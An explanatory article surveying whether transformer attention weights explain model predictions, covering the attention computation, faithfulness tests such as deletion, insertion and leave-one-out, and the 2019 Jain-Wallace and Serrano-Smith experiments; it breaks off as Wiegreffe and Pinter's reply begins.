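# Attention as an explanation of transformer models: methods, tests and limits

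## What attention computes and what counts as an explanation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image models, uses attention to move information between parts of its input. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and images into a grid of patches, and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. To update these vectors, an attention layer computes a row of attention weights for each token. These weights add up to one and set how strongly that token draws on each of the others. Because the weights are easy to extract and there is one for every token, people often lay them over a sentence or photograph as a heat map and call the highlighted parts the model's reason for its answer. Researchers have disputed this interpretation since 2019. Whether it is right depends partly on what the weights measure and partly on what one expects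 of an explanation.

### From alignment pictures to heat maps

Plots of attention weights are older than the transformer. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a network that turns typed text into handwriting by sliding a soft window along the characters. One figure plots the window's weights against the movement of the pen, and a bright line through the plot shows which letters correspond to which strokes.

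The habit of reading such weights as importance took hold a year later, in machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) addressed a weakness of earlier translation networks, which compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector and did worse as sentences got longer. Its model keeps one vector h_j for each source word. Before the model produces the i-th word of the translation, a small network scores how well each h_j fits the current state of the output. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights α_ij, and the model uses the weighted sum c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j to produce the word.

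Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights for four English sentences and their French translations, with source words along one side and target words along the other. Most of the bright squares fell on the diagonal, but their order reversed at "European Economic Area", as French word order requires. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word after it. They wrote that such a plot shows "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important". This claim is stronger than the plots support, because the weights show which vectors went into the sum, and they did not test whether removing a source word changed the translation. In support of the alignments, they reported that these "agree well with our intuition".

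Other researchers soon drew similar maps. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) shows attention maps from several models alongside reference alignments, and *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) maps the parts of a photograph that a captioning model attends to as it produces each word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, mentions more interpretable models as a side benefit of the design. Its appendix has a plot in which many of the attention weights of the verb "making" go to distant words that complete the phrase "making ... more difficult". According to *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), it was common practice by 2020 to treat attention, usually from a single layer, as a relevance score.

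### One row of attention

A transformer forms the same kind of weighted sum as the 2014 translation model but gets its scores in another way. Each attention layer multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token (multiply the entries pairwise and add them up). A softmax turns the results into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

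A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector and the softmax works on each row separately. The entry A_ij is the attention weight of token j in the update of token i. The division by √d keeps the scores small. If the entries of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training suffers. They write the step as one formula. Chefer and colleagues write it as two, which is more useful here, because a heat map shows A while the rest of the network receives only O.

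We can compute the row for "slept" in the three-token sequence "the cat slept", with d = 4. The query for "slept" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "slept". The value vectors have two entries each, to keep the sums short.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
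| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| cat | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |

The output for "slept" is the sum of the last column, (1.57, 1.82). A heat map of this row would show "cat" brightest and "the" almost dark. Yet "the" adds more to the output than "slept" does, 0.90 against 0.49, because its value vector is longer. The softmax also produces no negative weights, so the map cannot show that a token counted against the output. It makes the weights in each row add up to one, so some token will look bright even when the head extracts nothing useful.

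### The rest of the layer

A transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own three matrices, and therefore its own A. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. The model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer, each with d = 64.

A transformer layer contains other components besides its attention heads. A residual connection adds the layer's input to the attention output, so a token's old vector is carried forward regardless of how much weight the token gives itself. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Next, the layer applies a feed-forward block to each position separately. This block consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, and is also followed by a residual connection and normalisation.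 (Many later models normalise before each block instead of after it.) The feed-forward block moves no information between positions, but it can amplify or erase what attention has brought in. It also holds most of an encoder's parameters, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out in arguing that attention weights cover only one part of what a layer does. Chefer and colleagues go further and call it "myopic" to reduce queries, keys and values to the attention scores, even within a head.

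### Where queries, keys and values come from

The formulas do not specify which sequence supplies Q and which supplies K and V. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. When sequences from two modalities, such as a caption and an image, attend to each other, this is usually called co-attention.

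The original transformer was an encoder-decoder model for translation. Its encoder builds a representation of the source sentence, and its decoder attends to that representation as it produces the translation one token at a time. The model uses attention at three stages.

| Stage | Queries come from | Keys and values come from | Tokens that one row of weights covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | source sentence | source sentence | all source tokens |
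| Decoder self-attention | translation so far | translation so far | the current position and earlier ones |
| Cross-attention | translation so far | the encoder's output | all source tokens |

The decoder must not use words it has yet to produce, so its self-attention sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The first position in the decoder therefore gives itself a weight of exactly 1, whatever the text. The 2017 model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention sublayer, so it produces 144 separate weight matrices for a single translated sentence. Anyone who prints one heat map has chosen among these matrices or averaged them.

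The 2014 plots belong to the cross-attention row of the table. People who know both languages can check these weights, because they can say which French word translates which English one. Self-attention weights have no comparable reference. BERT, a 2018 model that only encodes text, and the GPT family, which only decodes it, have no cross-attention, so an attention map drawn from them relates a text to itself.

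### Context mixing

In the first layer, the value of "cat" depends on that token and its place in the sentence. After one round of attention, the vector at that position also contains information from "the" and "slept", and the second layer's weights apply to these mixed vectors. This is called context mixing. Information passes between positions until a hidden state (the vector at a position partway through the network) no longer represents its own token alone. The difficulty already existed in 2014, when Bahdanau and colleagues noted that each h_j contains information about the whole source sentence, with a focus on the words around the j-th.

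Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state of BERT. A token's contribution to its own position fell steadily with depth but usually remained the largest. They also trained a mapping from hidden states back to input tokens, which largely recovered the right token from among those in the same sentence, though less reliably in the later layers. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) analyzes single layers. It splits the vector at each position into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position itself, then divides the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. In models like BERT, which are trained to fill in missing words, this ratio was well below one half.

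The findings are compatible, because small amounts of mixing accumulate. If each layer replaced only a fifth of a vector with content from other positions, and the remaining shares multiplied, about 7 per cent of the original would be left after twelve layers (0.8 to the twelfth power). This calculation is crude, and both measurements concern models of BERT's generation, but it shows why a strong line between two words in an attention plot of a deep layer links positions whose contents are partly unknown. Brunner and colleagues list many papers that assume, without justification, that such positions still represent their original words. They include the original transformer paper, whose plot for "making" comes from layer five of six.

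### What a heat map can answer

A reader may ask quite different questions about the same attention map, such as where a head reads from at a given layer, which parts of the input changed the output, or whether the map will convince the person looking at it.

The attention weight is by definition the right measure of where a head reads from, though the head reads hidden states rather than words. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) oppose using attention as an explanation but accept studying what attention heads do as a fully legitimate aim.

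An attribution shows which inputs changed the output by giving each input token or image patch a score for its share in that output. This requires considering the whole path from the input to the prediction. Bastings and Filippova found that papers on attention as explanation often wanted attributions, usually for the benefit of a developer, and they asked why anyone would take them from attention when other methods compute them directly. Those methods generally follow the computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way, where the vectors may already combine information from several inputs. Bastings and Filippova also rejected convenience as a reason to use attention, since a single line of code gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review,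 still warns that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

An attribution also has to concern a particular output. An explanation is class-specific if it changes with the class or token one asks about, and raw attention weights do not. No class appears in softmax(QKᵀ/√d), and the network computes the weights before it has scores for the classes. A language model that has received "The capital of France is" has one set of weights, so the same map would have to explain both why "Paris" scored high and why "Lyon" scored low. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, has the same limitation; Chefer and colleagues observe that its result is fixed once the input is fixed. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) gives the example of an image with two dogs, where rollout tends to highlight both even when the prediction concerns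 only one. This does not matter if one only wants to know where a head reads from, but raw weights alone cannot fully explain why the model preferred one class to another.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how closely it matches what actually led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that convinces people, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and takes its explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing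 in it would make the judge doubt it.

They also show why we can't test whether an explanation is faithful by measuring whether people work better with it. A system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map was false as an account of the model. Such a system could still be useful. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster, and they accept that attention may be a useful explanation for that sort of user and purpose. The time saved is not evidence of faithfulness, though.

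On this view, human judgement of the maps is no better evidence of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. The agreement with intuition that Bahdanau and colleagues reported therefore supports the plausibility of their alignments but does not establish that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want proof that attention is interpretable by design. They treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and one can check these claims against the model, for instance by deleting those parts.

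Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every such check. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model did, and a determined critic will find those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked for degrees of faithfulness, for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of a yes or no. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Attention Explanation?* that the most faithful explanation would be the model itself, which nobody can read. The field has no agreed scale for faithfulness yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still describes it as an open problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

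## How an explanation is tested against the model

Most proxies for faithfulness assume that if an explanation correctly identifies the tokens that mattered, removing those tokens should change the output more than removing others. The tests differ in how many tokens they remove, in what order, and what replaces them.

### Removing one token

The leave-one-out score of token i is

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x∖i)

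where f(x) is the output under study, usually the probability of the predicted class, and x∖i is the input without token i. A positive score means that the token supported the prediction, and a negative score means that it counted against it. An input of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model. To test a heat map, one can check whether its brightest tokens are also those with the highest leave-one-out scores.

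The leave-one-out score fails when two tokens carry the same evidence. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂), both inputs are 1, and we remove an input by setting it to 0. The output stays at 1 if we remove either input alone, so both score zero, yet it falls to 0 if we remove both. A film review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" may behave this way. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model ignored a token. With f = min(x₁, x₂), the scores are too high instead. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

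Better scores for single tokens can't fully fix this. To predict every removal correctly for max, the scores φ₁ and φ₂ would have to satisfy φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which is impossible. The Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over all orders of removal, gives each input ½. This divides the credit fairly, but it predicts a drop of ½ when we remove x₁ alone, and the output doesn't drop.

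The size of such errors can be measured by infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs. They note that the result depends on which perturbations are included in the average. In the max example, if all three removals count equally, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.17 and the leave-one-out scores have 0.33. If only single removals count, the Shapley values have 0.25 and the leave-one-out scores have 0.

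### Removing many tokens in order

To draw a perturbation curve, one removes tokens one after another in the order that an explanation gives and records the output f_k after k removals. The area under the curve, for n tokens, is

AUC = (1/n) Σ_k (f_{k−1} + f_k) / 2, with k from 1 to n.

Positive perturbation removes the most relevant tokens first, so if the explanation is good, the output should fall fast and the area under the output curve should be small. Negative perturbation removes the least relevant tokens first, so the area should be large. Researchers who work with images usually call positive perturbation "deletion" and pair it with "insertion", which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant parts first. If insertion and negative perturbation use the same filler for missing parts, they produce the same inputs in reverse order, so their areas are equal.

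The table applies both curves to the max example, with a third input x₃ that has no effect on the output.

| Ranking | Outputs under deletion | Deletion area | Outputs under insertion | Insertion area | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

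Leave-one-out gives all three inputs zero. Deletion identifies the ranking that puts both useful inputs on top, but it can't distinguish the other two rankings. Insertion can't distinguish the first two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the difference in the last column as its faithfulness score for image models. It computes the score under two kinds of perturbation because earlier work had found the score sensitive to the choice of perturbation. Both curves depend only on how the scores rank the tokens, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.51 and 0.49.

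For text, the usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons for their predictions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when one removes the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, average both over several cut-offs:

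Comprehensiveness = mean over k of [f(x) − f(x without its top k%)]

Sufficiency = mean over k of [f(x) − f(top k% of x alone)]

with k = 5, 10, 20 and 50. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. In the max example, x₁ alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, since x₂ can do its work. The datasets in *ERASER* also include passages that human annotators marked as the reasons for each answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility.

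A classifier has one obvious output to track, while a language model that writes a paragraph makes a new prediction at every token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) handles this by tracking the likelihood of the text that the model originally wrote,

f(X) = exp( (1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | X, y_<t) ),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n tokens y_t, given the input X and the tokens before each one. It rescales each curve to run between 0 and 1 and replaces every point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. This keeps the curve from rising, but it also hides any token whose removal made the text more likely.

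*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution for generated text has no definite meaning until one specifies the output to explain, the tokens that may receive credit and what stays constant. A test has to perturb those tokens and recompute that output. In the paper's test on next-token predictions, the attribution ranking beat random orders on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. The paper also measured how far the scores were from adding up to the total change they were supposed to divide. That error correlated only weakly with performance on the deletion (−0.26) and insertion (−0.22) curves, so scores that add up correctly may still rank the tokens badly.

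A good insertion or deletion curve also doesn't show how the model reached its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these tests don't constrain the hidden computation. A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the prediction, given one choice of filler and step size, but the model may compute it differently internally than it did on the intact image.

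### Inputs unlike the training data

These tests run the model on damaged inputs. A sentence with half its words missing, or a photograph with grey squares, is unlike most of the training data, so the model may not behave sensibly on it. If the model's confidence falls, the missing tokens may have carried the evidence, or the remaining input may simply be strange. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution objection. According to Sarpong and Commey, Hooker and colleagues showed that the strangeness alone can make an attribution appear faithful.

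One response is to remove tokens in several ways and average the results. Liu and colleagues cut the token out, set the attention weights on it to zero, or replace it with a mask token (a zero vector for an image region). Cutting a word shifts the position of every later word, while a mask keeps the positions but inserts a symbol that ordinary text doesn't contain. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one side effect, but all three inputs are still unnatural. A generative model can instead fill the gaps with realistic content, but that model also needs checking.

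Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked share of features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. If the attribution is good, deleting the top-ranked features should reduce accuracy more. Because the new model is trained on inputs with features missing, such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. However, it evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Redundancy is a problem here too. If x₁ and x₂ always carry the same information, the new model can learn to use x₂, and its accuracy will hold up even if the original model relied on x₁.

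Soft perturbation damages the input at random, in proportion to the scores. The test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, sets it to zero otherwise, and measures how far the model's distribution over the next token moves. The soft version of sufficiency is

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the new distribution and the original one, and D₀ is that distance when every embedding is zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps tokens with the opposite probabilities and reports D / D₀.

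In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method does better on these measures if it gives high scores in general, because high scores keep more words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, the second-best result among eight methods. Several gradient methods kept about 20 words and reached just under 0.09.

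Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their mean equals a fixed value π. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, so the methods can be compared at values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, the random scores lost their advantage on soft sufficiency, but most methods still beat them only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the methods had misordered the top tokens or the models needed more context to do the task at all. They also acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

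Removing a token from a transformer's input also changes the attention weights among the remaining tokens, so Huang and Chan describe two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes attention from the altered input, so the result includes the effect of the changed weights. In the other, they hold the weights at their original values, so the result mainly reflects the loss of the token's content.

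### Support or suppression

A token can matter because it counts against the answer. A review might praise the service and call the food "horrible garbage"; if the model predicts a negative rating, the praise pulled the other way. Attention weights, which are never negative, miss this difference. Liu and colleagues argue that existing tests miss it too, and they propose a faithfulness violation test. It takes the token x* with the largest score w(x*) in absolute value, removes it and computes

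ΔC = f(x) − f(x∖x*).

The leave-one-out score of a token x*, written ΔC, is the drop in the model's confidence when that token is removed. A violation occurs when w(x*) · ΔC < 0, meaning that the explanation's score for the token, w(x*), and the measured effect have opposite signs. For raw attention, which is never negative, this means that removing the most-attended token made the model more confident.

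The test covered nine datasets for text classification, question answering and questions about images. Two of the models were transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The others added an attention layer to an older kind of network. The table gives the average share of violations, and later sections explain the methods.

| Method | Older networks with attention | Transformers |
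|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × length of the value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient (last layer in transformers) | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Partial LRP | – | 46.1% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| LRP × attention gradient, across layers | – | 26.5% |
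| Attention × gradient, across layers | – | 21.2% |

On the transformers, raw attention did barely better than random scores, but the older tests barely revealed this. Its comprehensiveness was 0.136, slightly above the 0.127 of last-layer attention × gradient, which had far fewer violations.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be able to represent both positive and negative effects. Their ablation supports this only in part. On Yelp reviews, raw attention violated the test in 31% of cases and attention × gradient in 2%. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave a rate of 16%, and keeping only its size, which can't represent suppression, gave 15%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing a better top token.

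The test checks only one token per input, and it does so by removing that token, so the out-of-distribution objection applies. It also counts ΔC = 0 as a pass. In the max example, an attribution that points to x₁ passes even though removing x₁ has no effect. A pass therefore shows only that removing the top token did not change C in the wrong direction.

### Agreement with another method

Another test compares one explanation with another. Jain and Wallace used it in 2019, in the paper that began the dispute over attention, and later work treated higher agreement with established methods as evidence of greater faithfulness. The usual measure is Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same n tokens, one counts the pairs that both put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

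τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.1 means that the rankings agree on the order of 55% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether five established explanation methods agree with each other. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many masked copies of the input, and integrated gradients sums the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with a reference value. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The models were DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions. For attention, the researchers used rollout on the transformer and the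 raw weights on the BiLSTM. The tasks were sentiment classification of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), inference between sentences (MNLI and SNLI) and spotting duplicate questions (Quora), with 500 examples from each dataset.

Attention correlated weakly with the five other methods, from 0.05 to 0.27 on DistilBERT and from 0.01 to 0.32 on the BiLSTM. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study, gives averages that exclude pairs of methods related by construction. On DistilBERT, the other methods correlated even less with one another (0.11 on average) than with attention (0.17), while on the BiLSTM they correlated more with one another (0.43) than with attention (0.18). For duplicate questions on DistilBERT, the correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT was only 0.003. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 on that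 model.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test of an explanation. Under that test, at most one of these methods could be close to the truth about DistilBERT. But several rankings may be equally faithful, and τ gives a swap between two unimportant words the same weight as a swap at the top of the ranking. For the review "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the heat maps looked broadly alike, yet the average τ was 0.01. Sarpong and Commey add that methods often measure different things, for instance because they compare the input with different baselines, so disagreement may reveal nothing about the model. High agreement is also weak evidence, since two methods can make the same mistake.

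In the 2021 version of their study, Neely and colleagues recommended using established diagnostic tests instead. In the 2022 version, they suggested also asking people whether the explanations fit human intuition. This human check measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

### Planted reasons and prediction

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true reasons for a prediction, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers can get around this by planting a reason themselves. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. Then they check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. If it does not, it has missed something the model is known to use. If it does, it may still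 do less well on real models, which may rely on subtler combinations of words. Neely and colleagues cite work with known rankings in which a Shapley-based method did worse as the datasets became more complex.

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a model's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model has learned, and then recomputing the maps. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining the model. Guided backpropagation, a popular method for images, failed this test. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, because a method can react to the weights and still be uninformative.

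Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by what they help an observer predict. They studied written explanations that language models gave of their own answers, not token scores, but the procedure needs no damaged inputs. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question taken from real data. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

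NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37. A gain shows that the explanation carries information about the model's behaviour on nearby inputs, though not that it describes the steps inside the model. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

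## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

The dispute began when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a model's output. If they are, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true in their experiments.

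Most of their results come from a BiLSTM, which produces a hidden state h_t at each word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight α_t, and the model computes its prediction as

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

where θ is a vector of learned output weights and σ turns the score into a probability. Only one linear layer stands between the weighted sum and the answer, so the weights act on the output more directly than in a transformer. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, detecting diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

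### Weak agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each input by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. The table shows the average τ for some of their datasets, with a range where the two classes differ.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
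|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. The much higher values in that column suggest that the recurrent encoder causes most of the disagreement. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "waste" may contain information from any word in the review, but a heat map assigns all of that state's attention weight to "waste".

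Neely and colleagues later found that established explanation methods often disagree with each other, which makes low correlation a poor argument against any one of them. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. In their BiLSTMs, leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except in inference between sentences. They accepted that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth about a model, and that irrelevant words may lower τ. Attention might also agree with the other measures on the few most important words, which τ over a whole text would not show.

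### Different weights, same prediction

In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed a trained model's attention weights while keeping its hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights for each input 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many inputs, the output changed little, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For one negative film review, the model's predicted probability of a positive verdict was 0.01, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

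They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones without changing the prediction. For each input they looked for weights α̃ that

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε.

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that share no tokens. The limit ε on the TVD was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. On many inputs, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", and both gave a probability of 0.01.

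They argue that a heat map implies the highlighted words are responsible for the prediction. But in these results, weights on entirely different words produce the same prediction, and "waste" and "was" cannot both be primarily responsible for it. Nothing about the prediction favours the original map over the other, so we can't conclude that the model made its prediction because it attended to "waste".

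Different attention weights that give the same prediction are easy to find because the score of a binary classifier is a weighted average, Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t = θ · h_t is the score that the state at word t would give by itself. If three words have scores of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0) both give 2. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, which allows far more combinations. The encoder may also have spread the same evidence over all the states, so that every s_t is close to 2 and any weights give nearly the same score. Shuffling the weights would often change the score in the first case, so attention does affect the prediction there, but it would hardly matter in the second. The small effect of random shuffling suggests that the second case applied to many of the BiLSTMs.

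The clearest exception was the Diabetes data. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found no very different weights that kept the output the same. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries almost determine the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves away from them.

They also noted two weaknesses in their argument, both of which became central to the reply. A prediction may have several good explanations, of which attention shows only one, and the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights itself.

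### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran a less demanding test of attention. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those states represent. Attention can therefore pass the test even if the encoder mixes information from different words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one and ran the classification layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk in a way that never happens in training.

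Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

Erasing the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. But even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, erasing either one often had nearly the same effect. In more than four-fifths of the documents, neither erasure changed the decision of the recurrent models that attended to sentences, although most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since any one of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sport.

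They therefore erased states one after another, starting at the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. The ideal is the smallest set of states whose removal changes the decision, but finding it would mean trying every subset, so they compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and by the product of gradient and weight. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer erasures, the set selected by attention is not the smallest.

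Erasing in order of attention usually flipped the decision with fewer erasures than erasing in random order, but often with more than erasing in order of the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision first on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In ten of the 16 such models, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on more than half of the documents.

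Under all the rankings, many states had to be erased before the decision changed. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median fraction erased was 1 or very close to it, even though Serrano and Smith had excluded documents whose decision never changed. A softmax over hundreds of words typically gives a few words large weights and the rest tiny ones, so a heat map appears to explain the decision with just those few words. Often, though, erasing them left the decision unchanged, and it changed only after many of the words with tiny weights were erased too.

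The results also depended on the encoder. Decisions flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder, in which each state could draw on only two neighbours to either side, than with a recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and warned against treating it as the justification for a decision.

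### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights.

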